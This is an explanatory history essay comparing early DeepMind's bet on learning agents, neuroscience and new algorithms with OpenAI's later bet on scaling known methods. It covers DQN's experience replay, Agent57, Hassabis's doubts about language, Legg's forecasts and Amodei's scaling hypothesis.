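# Betting on deep learning and betting on scaling: early DeepMind, OpenAI and who foresaw language models

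## What the two bets claimed and why they are easily confused

The laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks, when most AI researchers thought the goal eccentric. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, and Dario Amodei joined in 2016.

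Legg, Hassabis, Sutskever and Amodei are all known for worrying early about what advanced AI might do, and for being right about neural networks when most of their field was not. That reputation is broadly accurate, but the DeepMind pair and the OpenAI pair made different predictions about neural networks. DeepMind's founders expected general intelligence to come from agents that learn by acting, with the help of new algorithms and ideas from neuroscience. Between about 2017 and 2020, a group at OpenAI came to think that existing methods, with far more computing power and data, would get most of the way to general intelligence.

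The two bets are easily merged. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) asked who in 2010 could have predicted the decade that followed, and answered that almost nobody could, apart from a few diehards such as Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei. The prediction combined the claims that deep learning would drive out rival approaches, that networks would grow to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and that new abilities would appear in them without anyone building them in. Someone could easily have foreseen the success of deep learning without foreseeing that size would produce new abilities. Branwen knows this, and elsewhere in the essay sharply distinguishes DeepMind from OpenAI.

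The people involved also gave outsiders good reason to group them together. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Robert Wiblin (2017) asked Amodei how OpenAI differed from DeepMind. Amodei answered that the two had very similar research agendas, views on how AI works and focus on safety, and that the main differences were OpenAI's smaller size and some aspects of culture that were hard to describe. Legg and Amodei had just written a paper together. According to the programme in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, they had sat on the same panel about safety research in January 2017, at a conference in Asilomar, California. Hassabis also spoke there, and Sutskever attended.

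### Who was worried

In this report, "risk-concerned" describes people who said before about 2020 that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and who also worked on AI or forecast its progress. The cut-off matters because so many people began saying this after 2022.

Legg and Amodei both took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. In a 2011 interview Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast that TIME traces to his reading of the futurist Ray Kurzweil a decade earlier. In the same interview he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity, though he did not think this was the default outcome. He had also co-led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that arises when, for example, designers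 give a system the wrong objective.

The early evidence for Hassabis is that GeekWire named him among the supporters of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). One of the principles is that planning and mitigation should be in proportion to the expected impact of AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks".

Of the four, Sutskever has the thinnest early record of concern about catastrophe from AI. He, Legg and Hassabis signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), but it refers only to "avoiding potential pitfalls", not to catastrophe. All four signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Sutskever's signature on that statement is much stronger evidence of concern than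 the 2015 letter, but it comes too late to show that he was concerned early on.

### The basic terms

**Deep learning** means training neural networks with many layers to learn from data, instead of programming the rules by hand. For example, nobody can write down a rule that picks out every photograph of a cat, but an engineer can show a network thousands of labelled photographs and run a procedure that adjusts its parameters slightly after each mistake, until mistakes become rare.

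**Reinforcement learning** (RL) means training a system by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. A dog that gets a treat for sitting learns this way, and has to work out for itself what earned the treat. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Many tasks have no score, and the paper that Legg and Amodei wrote together addressed this problem. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of his views, people compared pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a second model learned to predict their choices, so that its predictions could replace the score.

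A **language model** is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, as a phone keyboard does when it suggests the next word. It needs no labels or rewards, because any document already shows what comes next. **Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. Later stages adapt it to particular jobs.

Branwen explains how learning to predict text could produce something like intelligence. The explanation uses the uncertainty left in each character, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss. A model that guesses at random has 8 bits of uncertainty per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People reach something like 0.7. (Branwen offers these figures as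 illustrations, not measurements.) To get from fluency to the human level, a model has to learn harder things, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. Each such case lowers the uncertainty by only a tiny fraction of a bit, and a model can achieve these reductions only by getting the facts and the reasoning right.

**Compute** is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about 10,000 years for the same work. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took an estimated 1,860 petaflop/s-days. DeepMind also did huge training runs, so its disagreement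 with OpenAI was not about whether compute matters.

### A short timeline

- **2010:** Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- **2012:** AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Krizhevsky trained it on two consumer graphics cards, and Branwen puts the cost of the whole machine at perhaps $1,500.
- **2015:** OpenAI starts up as a nonprofit.
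- **2016:** DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one.
- **2017:** Researchers at Google publish the transformer, a network design that trains efficiently on large amounts of text and that OpenAI's GPT models use.
- **2020:** OpenAI announces GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2.
- **2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT, and language models reach the general public.

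The order of events matters when comparing the bets. In 2010 nobody had a general-purpose learning method that plainly improved with more compute. Branwen, who first came across the idea of scaling in 2004 and found it unconvincing, says there was nothing yet to scale. When DeepMind's founders said in 2010 that AGI would need new algorithms, this was close to common sense among the few people who believed in neural networks at all. By 2018 the transformer existed, and the same claim had become much more contestable.

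### Three separate questions

Anyone who bet on the future of AI in the 2010s was taking a position, knowingly or not, on at least three questions. The first was whether trained neural networks would lead to AGI, rather than hand-written rules or some other kind of program. The second was whether those networks would learn mainly by acting for reward or by predicting data. The third was whether scaling up known methods would be enough or new algorithms would be needed.

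| Question | Early DeepMind view | Scaling view at OpenAI, by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Will trained neural networks be the route to AGI? | Yes | Yes |
| Will they learn mainly by acting for reward or by predicting data? | Acting for reward | Predicting data, with reward added later |
| Will known methods at larger scale be enough? | No, new algorithms are needed | Yes, for most of the way |

The usual story credits everyone involved with betting on deep learning. They deserve the credit, because in 2010, by Branwen's estimate, the believers in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and three of them were founding DeepMind. But DeepMind and OpenAI both made this bet, so it doesn't distinguish them.

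The other two rows don't have to go together either. OpenAI bet on both reward and known methods with OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, recalled that people thought the reinforcement learning of the day had no chance at the game, and that the surprise was how well existing methods worked at the right scale. This fits what Amodei told Wiblin in 2017, that reinforcement learning was what OpenAI and DeepMind had in common. The table's right-hand column therefore describes the views the scaling group ended up with. Some of its members believed in scale before they believed that text prediction was the thing to scale.

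It was reasonable to doubt that models should learn from prediction rather than from reward. Hassabis's doubts concerned grounding, the link between words and the things they stand for. To Branwen, the argument for pretraining seemed logically impeccable but too good to be true. A model with a low enough error would have to be intelligent, but nothing guaranteed that a real model would ever reach that error. It might need to be absurdly large or need more text than exists, or it might keep learning surface facts without ever learning the reasoning underneath. These are empirical worries, and before GPT-3 there was little evidence to settle them.

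Before GPT-3 came out, researchers were already known to disagree about whether existing methods would be enough to reach AGI. Karen Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, described two theories. One holds that all the necessary techniques exist and only need to be scaled and assembled. The other holds that deep learning will not be enough and the field needs a new paradigm. Hao placed most researchers somewhere between the two and OpenAI almost entirely at the scale-and-assemble end. The early DeepMind view belongs in the middle, because its holders wanted to keep neural networks but also invent a good deal more.

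This question mattered to people worried about risk. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei thought in July 2017 that the danger would be much higher if AGI needed only extensions of current methods and a lot of scaling, because there would be less time to learn how to give such systems the right goals. If AGI needed many new breakthroughs, progress would be slower and safety research would have more time to keep up. He did not say which case was true.

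### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

Branwen's essay, dated 28 May 2020 and expanded over the following months, supplied the names many people now use for the disagreement.

The **strong scaling hypothesis** holds that once someone finds a scalable architecture, meaning a network design that applies fairly uniformly to many kinds of problem, as the brain seems to, it is enough to train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour then emerges by itself, because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Under this hypothesis, finding the architecture takes at least one good idea, but a long list of further ideas is not needed. A believer in 2020 therefore also had to believe that the transformer, or something else that already existed, was good enough.

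The **weak scaling hypothesis**, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still find the right algorithms, in effect rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module, and that compute is valuable mainly because it helps them search. The modules may be enormous and expensive. On this view, each module can be scaled up once it exists, and no special ingredient separates people from rats, so a human-level system would be a larger version of a rat-level one. This is still a strong claim about scale, but the payoff from scaling comes only after people have invented and tuned the modules.

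Neither definition specifies whether a network should learn from reward or from prediction. Branwen treats that question separately, as the pretraining thesis, and describes OpenAI's bet in 2020 as including simple reinforcement learning on top of large, simple networks.

"Weak" and "strong" have since acquired a second meaning. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define the weak version as the claim only that error falls with compute along a predictable curve (a scaling law), and the strong version as the claim that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that only the weak version is testable, because the strong one makes no exact prediction about which abilities will appear or when. A person can accept their weak version and reject Branwen's strong one without contradiction.

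Branwen's labels also come from someone who worked at neither laboratory and was writing after GPT-3's results were known. Branwen wrote "as far as I can tell" when introducing the judgement that DeepMind did not share OpenAI's faith in scaling. In a footnote, Branwen narrows the claim further, applying the weak hypothesis to Hassabis in particular and expressing uncertainty about Legg, whose forecast of AGI around 2028 relied heavily on the growth of computing power.

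## The early DeepMind view: learning agents, neuroscience and new algorithms

Before DeepMind, Hassabis was a chess prodigy and a teenage programmer, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on how to define machine intelligence mathematically, and then took a research post at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. Both bet on learning agents and new algorithms, but for different reasons. Judging by the published record, the doubts about language were mainly Hassabis's.

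### Intelligence as success in many environments

People usually call someone intelligent for coping with many kinds of problem, including new ones. Legg and Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who supervised his thesis, turned this idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth.

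Nobody can use the formula directly. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that K is not computable and that its value depends on an arbitrary choice of "reference machine", roughly the programming language. But the formula does show that Legg saw intelligence as the ability to act and collect reward. A machine that could only write essays would do well only in environments that reward essays.

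This is also why video games appealed to him as a test. They are cheap, varied environments with a built-in reward. David Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that Legg, at a talk in London in October 2009, described a program named MC-AIXI that could learn noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, mazes and simple computer games such as Pac-Man without being given a strategy for any of them. In his 2011 interview, Legg suggested that a sign of human-level AI being near would be a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another.

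### The brain as the only working example

In July 2017, Hassabis, Kumaran and two co-authors published the fullest statement of the neuroscience side of the view, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, in *Neuron*. They argue that the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast and that probably very few of them work, so a researcher who tries designs at random will fail. They write that the human brain is "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible", so it makes sense to look there for clues.

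Legg had made nearly the same argument in 2009, in the comments under one of his blog posts. He said many people had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but he took the brain's use of it as a good hint that it could be part of a working design. As such hints accumulate, he wrote, the space to search for a working design "contracts exponentially".

This argument is stronger than it may sound, partly because neither man wanted to copy the brain neuron by neuron. Hassabis and colleagues distinguished their approach from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to simulate neural circuits in biological detail. They wanted to know what problems the brain solves and what procedures it uses, and they cared much less about how its cells carry out those procedures. They treated biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement".

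They expected neuroscience to suggest new algorithms and to help researchers decide which existing ones deserved more effort. If a method performs badly in a computer but turns out to be central to how the brain works, the engineering is probably at fault, and the method is worth pursuing further.

Their best example of this second kind of help is temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the change between one prediction and the next without waiting for the final reward. A chess player who realises that a seemingly comfortable position is lost can learn from that moment, before the game ends. Researchers developed the method alongside studies of animal conditioning. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain fire in a pattern that closely resembles the method's error signal.

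The weak point is that we don't know which of the brain's many features matter. Hassabis and colleagues stressed that the brain is modular, with separate systems for memory, language and control, and that it does not learn by applying one overall principle within "a uniform and undifferentiated neural network". Someone who believed in scaling could instead point to how similar one patch of cortex is to the next, and conclude that a uniform network was the right thing to build. The brain's existence proves that general intelligence is possible, but doesn't settle which reading is right.

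### How replay got from the hippocampus to Atari

DeepMind's researchers gave experience replay as an example more often than any other. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a plain-language companion to the *Neuron* paper, begins with rats. When a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire in a sequence that tracks its position. When the rat later rests, the same cells fire in the same order, as if it were running the maze in its head. If experimenters disrupt this replay, the rat does worse on the task afterwards.

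A theory from the 1990s explains the purpose of replay by proposing that the brain has two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new event after a single exposure, while the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, slowly learns general patterns. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent memories, and the neocortex gradually absorbs them alongside older ones. The theory's inventors were partly trying to explain why brains avoid catastrophic forgetting, a fault of artificial neural networks. When a network learns task A and then task B, the changes it makes for B tend to overwrite what it had learned for A.

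DeepMind met a version of this fault when it built DQN (short for deep Q-network), a program that learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. A game produces many frames a second, and each is almost identical to the last. A network that learns from them in order spends a long stretch on one kind of situation, adjusts itself to that, and becomes unstable. DQN avoids this by keeping a memory:

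1. The agent looks at the screen, chooses a joystick movement, and sees the next screen and any points it has won.
2. It saves the old screen, the movement, the points and the new screen together as one experience. When the store is full, the oldest experience drops out.
3. It draws a random batch of experiences from the store, so that moments from many different stretches of play sit side by side.
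4. For each one, it compares its earlier prediction of future points with a better estimate, and adjusts the network slightly to close the gap.

The last step is temporal-difference learning again. Suppose the network predicted that moving left would bring in 5 more points. The agent moved left and won 1 point, and the network now predicts that the best next move will bring in 6 more. If a point one move later is worth 99 per cent of an immediate one, the better estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.94. The old prediction was 1.94 too low, so training raises it a little. Because the experience stays in the store, the agent can learn from it many times.

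Hassabis and colleagues described this store as "a very primitive hippocampus", and said that theories of the brain's memory systems had directly inspired it. DeepMind researchers improved DQN in 2015 by replaying more valuable experiences more often, and there was already evidence that rats do something similar. In *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020) later found that rats learning a new route to a reward preferentially replayed the places connected with the reward. The rats' hippocampal cells also replayed an efficient route that the animals had never taken.

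It is less clear how much of this came from neuroscience. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay in reinforcement learning, under that name, in the early 1990s to get more learning out of each experience. An engineer could have arrived at DQN's memory store from Lin's work alone. It is safer to conclude that neuroscience gave DeepMind a reason to take an existing technique seriously, which is one of the two kinds of help that Hassabis and colleagues hoped for. The history only partly supports their stronger claim of direct inspiration.

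Ideas have also moved from AI back to neuroscience. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (2021) uses a DQN to model how animals unlearn a habit, and proposes simulating damage to the hippocampus by shrinking the agent's replay memory. *Model-Based and Model-Free Replay Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning in Neurorobotics* (Massi, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2022) reports that replay methods from AI are useful for modelling what rodents' brains do during navigation, but that how the brain organises replay is still unclear.

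In Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis said that an extended version of the two-systems theory was likely to continue to provide a framework for the pursuit of AGI as well as for neuroscience.

### Memory, planning and exploration

Replay was one part of a larger programme. The *Neuron* paper in effect lists abilities that brains have and AI systems lacked or had only in crude form, with a candidate algorithm for many of them. Three of the abilities concern memory.

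DQN uses its stored experiences only to adjust its network slowly. An animal can also act on a single memory, such as by returning to a rock where it found food yesterday. To imitate this, DeepMind built agents that kept a table of game situations with the best score that had followed from each. For a new screen, the agent looked up the most similar old ones and chose the movement that had led to the highest scores. These agents learned much faster than DQN early on, when they had little experience.

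People also hold information in mind while they work on it, as when they add up a bill. Psychologists call this working memory and model it as a controller with separate storage. DeepMind's differentiable neural computer had the same layout, with a neural network that could write to and read from an external memory. It learned to find the shortest route through a network resembling a subway map. Critics of neural networks had argued that this kind of problem would always need explicit symbols.

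To deal with catastrophic forgetting, DeepMind drew on evidence that the brain makes some connections harder to change once they have proved important. Its method, elastic weight consolidation, in effect attaches a spring to each parameter after the first task. The more a parameter mattered for that task, the stiffer its spring, so learning the second task mostly changes parameters that mattered little for the first.

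Planning was harder. DQN mostly reacts. It has learned which movements tend to lead to reward in each situation, but it does not look ahead, so it is slow to learn and inflexible when circumstances change. A rat that only reacts will keep pressing a lever for cheese after the cheese has started to make it ill, because it has to relearn the value of pressing it by experience. A rat that plans can work out that pressing leads to cheese and cheese leads to illness, and stop at once.

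AlphaGo could search ahead through possible moves because the rules of Go are known exactly. In most of life, an agent has to learn how the world works before it can imagine what will happen next. As a neuroscientist, Hassabis had worked with Eleanor Maguire on how the hippocampus helps people construct imagined scenes. He and his co-authors thought the brain might show how to combine a learned model of the world with a system that makes decisions. In 2017 they still described that as a challenge for future work.

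The paper has no separate section on exploration, the problem of finding rewards in the first place. Legg's 2009 inventory of the brain's reinforcement learning system did include a related idea, a kind of internal reward for cues that carry information. Exploration was an obvious gap in DQN. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. An agent that moves at random almost never gets that far, so it has no points to learn from.

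Agent57, which DeepMind announced in March 2020, combined many of these parts and was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It learned from stored experiences, favouring the more informative ones, and used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from moment to moment, as a form of working memory. It also kept an episodic memory of the situations it had already seen in the current game and rewarded itself for reaching different ones. A separate controller adjusted how much the agent explored and how much weight it gave to distant rewards.

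Agent57 is one of the best examples of the early DeepMind view in practice. Researchers identified missing abilities, built a part to supply each one, and combined the parts until the agent succeeded on the whole benchmark. This took nearly 80 billion frames of play, or about 40 years at 60 frames a second. The same method worked across games, but each game needed its own training run, and nothing a network learned in one game carried over to the next. In 2011 Legg had asked for agents that could both learn a wide range of games and transfer understanding between them, and Agent57 achieved only the first.

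### Hassabis's two doubts about language

In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues listed several areas for future work: intuitive physics, learning from few examples, transferring skills, imagination and planning, and the use of neuroscience tools to analyse networks. They did not include language, an omission that goes back to the beginning of DeepMind.

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him. In a chapter excerpted in UX Magazine, Mallaby writes that DeepMind's business plan listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". Hassabis saw language as a system of symbols and thought it could not by itself teach a machine to be intelligent. The machine would have to experience the world, either through a robot body or by acting in something like a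 game.

He gave Mallaby two reasons. One was the grounding problem. An AI system of the 1990s might have a database with the entry "a dog has legs", but it couldn't tell which pixels were the legs when shown a real dog. Hassabis also used to ask himself how much anyone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash, or what it feels like to pick one up. He cited a school of thought in neuroscience that holds that nobody can properly perceive the world without acting in it.

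This criticism was right about the 1990s systems. Their databases contained only what somebody had typed in, and nothing forced the entries to fit together into a picture of the world. In 2010 it was reasonable to think of a language-based AI as a system of this kind. But a language model has to learn what usually happens to dropped glasses to predict text about them. The Wikipedia thought experiment shows that Hassabis also doubted machines that learn from text, where his criticism was much weaker.

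He has since told Mallaby that grounding was "the first thing I misjudged", and that language turned out to be more grounded than he had thought. He thinks language models learn grounding from the people who test them and give them feedback, because those people have experienced the world directly.

That explanation seems incomplete. Feedback from testers comes after pretraining and is tiny next to the text used in pretraining. GPT-3 could answer many everyday questions about the physical world in 2020, before OpenAI had trained it on such feedback. It seems more likely that most of the grounding was already in the text, because its writers had dropped glasses and carried shopping. Hassabis's remark that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought" fits this view better than his explanation does.

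His other reason was the variety of human life. He told Mallaby that five or ten years earlier he would have put the number of things people could do or experience at close to infinite, perhaps 10^50 bits of information. Text could cover only a tiny fraction of that, so he would have expected a model trained on the whole internet to be pathetic, many orders of magnitude short of understanding civilisation. Since the models are good, he concludes that human experience must be much less varied than he thought. The internet's roughly fourteen trillion words seem to capture most of it, so he now puts the number of possible human experiences at around 10^13.

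This conclusion doesn't follow either, at least as Mallaby reports it. A model doesn't need an example of every situation to handle them all. A child who has learned to carry digits can do any sum after a few dozen exercises, though there are infinitely many sums. Similarly, a language model might do well because human life is less varied than it looks, or because the variety comes from a manageable number of patterns that combine in endless ways. The success of language models shows that Hassabis's old expectation was wrong, but not that there are only ten trillion things to experience.

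Hassabis gave Mallaby this account after ChatGPT came out, and people tidy up their past reasons. The business plan is good evidence that he had a low opinion of language from the start. The published excerpt includes no such early document for the argument from variety, which may be partly a later reconstruction. The grounding argument also fits DeepMind's work better. For most of a decade, the company built agents and put them in games, as one would expect if it believed machines must act in order to understand.

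### What Legg's confidence rested on

Legg's reasons are easier to date because he published them at the time, in year-end reviews of his predictions on his blog. The review for 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), begins with computing power. Legg plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and expected the growth to continue. He also noted that graphics cards had made it about 100 times faster to train deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learned without labelled examples.

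From this he concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. A later believer in scaling would not have drawn that conclusion. He thought more power would still help, because it would let researchers succeed with less efficient algorithms and give them "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms", a phrase Branwen borrows in describing the weak scaling hypothesis.

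The second half of the post is about the brain. Legg had learned far more neuroscience that year than ever before, and to him the brain resembled "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with layers of increasing abstraction for perception and action, precise control of movement, and a reinforcement learning system underneath. He had asked leading experts whether they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning within ten years, and they told him they already had a good idea of how it worked. He repeated the message in a talk at Oxford in March 2010. In the abstract, published in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), he said that the emerging picture of the brain offered useful design insights for AGI.

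Legg was much less hopeful about the cortex, which he called "the really tough nut to crack". He thought the neuroscientists studying it would not be much use to people building AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would, within ten years, produce generative models powerful enough to do the cortex's job. A generative model learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce more of the same, and language models are generative models of text. So Legg was already betting on machine learning over neuroscience for the largest and least understood part of his design. This was far from a forecast of GPT-3, but it was closer to one than anything in Hassabis's case.

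One commenter on the post had read a fair number of neuroscience papers that year and found nothing that seemed distinctly relevant to AGI. Carl Shulman, also commenting, told Legg that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed very strongly with his estimates. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right", and added that cognitive science struck him as shaky and speculative, and that the solid progress was coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

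Legg was worried by the route to AGI he thought most likely, which helps explain why he hoped Tenenbaum was right. Wood reports that the last slide of Legg's talk in London a few weeks earlier set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Powerful desktop computers would be common, and researchers would understand deep belief networks and the brain's reinforcement learning. Many groups would then build brain-like AGI designs, and some would get to run them on the largest supercomputers, with unpredictable results. There would be no practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

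When Patel asked him in 2023 how he had arrived at his forecast so early, Legg did not mention neuroscience and said he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make methods that could use them more and more valuable and give people every incentive to find them. He thought that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that big things would start to happen then.

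This sounds more like a scaling argument than what he wrote in 2009, so it may owe something to hindsight, but the 2009 post partly supports him. In it he said he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI for 2025 for the past ten years, so he had the date before he turned to neuroscience. After a year of reading about the brain, he still thought about 2025 was most likely. Legg seems to have based the date on the growth of computing, and he used neuroscience to picture what the machine would look like. The 2023 account leaves out how much he was relying on that picture when DeepMind began. He hadn't dropped it completely by 2023, since he told Patel that a memory like the hippocampus would need a change of architecture.

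Data also plays a bigger part in the later account. In another post, *The Teenies*, Legg (2010) did predict that growing data, computing power and better algorithms would make machine learning more important. But the reasons he gave there for expecting more groups to start AGI projects were faster computers, better algorithms and a better understanding of the brain.

Prediction was central to Legg's theoretical work. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, combines a perfect predictor with a search for rewarding actions. Legg told Patel that anyone with a good enough predictor had "solved a lot of the problem already", and that language models fitted what he had written in his thesis. Patel pointed out that the thesis discussed measuring intelligence by how well a system could fill in missing words in a text.

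He also recognised early why language was hard. In a 2010 comment on *The Teenies*, he argued that near-perfect machine translation would require a computer to understand the nature of the world, so it might not arrive until something close to AGI did. Branwen started from the same observation when arguing for pretraining, but concluded that training on text could produce that understanding. Legg did not suggest in either post training a very large model on text to see how far it would go.

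## The scaling view at OpenAI: known methods with far more compute and data

Between 2017 and 2020, OpenAI trained larger and larger models on text to see what they would learn, an approach Legg had not proposed in 2010. The people who led this work now say they had long believed in scale. Some of them did believe in it early, but their writing at the time was more cautious than their recollections.

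### Sutskever on conviction

Sutskever gave the best-known statement of the scaling view, which Branwen quotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He said that people in machine learning hadn't thought neural networks could do much, although the ideas "were all there", and that the field lacked compute and supervised data (examples that people have labelled with the right answer). Even with both, researchers needed "conviction that if you take the right stuff, which already exists", and combine it with a lot of data and compute, it will work.

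The mention of supervised data suggests that he was thinking of successes such as AlexNet rather than language models. The remark is good evidence of his attitude to neural networks in general, but weaker evidence that he expected text prediction to be the thing worth scaling. By the summer of 2019 he was saying that with enough compute and data the networks would "do amazing things", and comparing the process to alchemy.

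He seems to have thought differently much earlier. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he told Musk in an email that solving "concepts" would not be enough to produce AI, because other problems would remain. He added that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that large computer clusters would help but mattered less. The exchange, which OpenAI later published, was partly about recruiting the best people, and this may have led him to stress ideas over computing power. Even so, his email was closer to what Hassabis and Legg were saying at the time than to the scaling hypothesis.

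Amodei remembers Sutskever sounding like a believer in scale even before that email. They met shortly before OpenAI started, and one of the first things Sutskever told him was that the models "just want to learn". This is compatible with the email, since a person can think that networks learn readily once they have good data and enough room, and also that a few essential ideas are still missing.

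### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), Amodei told Patel that he formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017. His first job in AI was in Andrew Ng's group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, where his task was to build the best speech recognition system he could. He had plenty of data and graphics cards, so he tried the simplest things, such as more layers, longer training and more data, and saw very consistent patterns. He thinks he was lucky to get this task, because a postdoctoral researcher has to come up with something that looks clever and new.

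At first Amodei assumed that this was a fact about speech. Sutskever's remark persuaded him that it was general, and over the next few years he saw the same pattern in Dota 2 and robotics. He thought that robotics, which many people took as a counterexample, was only short of data, and that the pattern held within the data available.

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had written the idea down in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its message was that clever new techniques matter very little and only a few things matter a lot. He thinks he listed seven: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical points about keeping the numbers inside the network stable.

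The document does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't check its wording or date. Amodei said that he held the hypothesis in 2017 and that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have meant that colleagues were already working on GPT-1, or he may be off by a year. Either date would put the document before *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods using more compute keep beating methods built on human cleverness.

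Amodei also said that the document was not about language models in particular. He gave both predicting text and reaching a goal for reward as examples of an objective that can keep scaling. As he describes it, the document took a position on whether known methods would be enough but left open whether networks should learn from prediction or from reward.

Less evidence survives from those years. According to the blogger's July 2017 summary, Amodei had not said whether scaling would be enough. In 2018 he and colleagues published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of how fast the largest training runs were growing, so he was thinking about scale by then.

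Some of his later recollections also point to dates after 2017. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 it was "a 50/50 thing", though he thought it far more likely than other people did. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that he and the group who later left to found Anthropic were among the first to recognise the scaling hypothesis, in 2019 and 2020. These accounts are consistent if he had a general hunch by 2017 and got strong evidence for language models two years later. The later dates deserve more weight because papers from those years support them.

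### Why predicting text might produce general ability

Amodei was drawn to language because predicting the next word often requires solving a harder problem. To continue "two plus two equals", a model needs the answer. In a story, Mary might put an object in a room, and Chuck might take it away without her seeing. To predict what Mary thinks, the model has to keep track of her false belief as well as the facts. Psychologists test young children with stories like this.

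Branwen makes the same point by following a model as its error falls. Once it has learned letters and spelling, it improves by learning which words go together. "Washington" becomes more likely after "Jefferson", so the model can give a W more probability and, once the W appears, predict the rest with near certainty. This brings its error below 3 bits per character. Then words such as "President" and "after" begin to help, and at about 2 bits the model can write "Jefferson was President after Washington", though it may also write the reverse. Older methods that count which words follow which start to fall behind here. They can memorise ever longer chunks of text, but they cannot learn to close a bracket opened much earlier.

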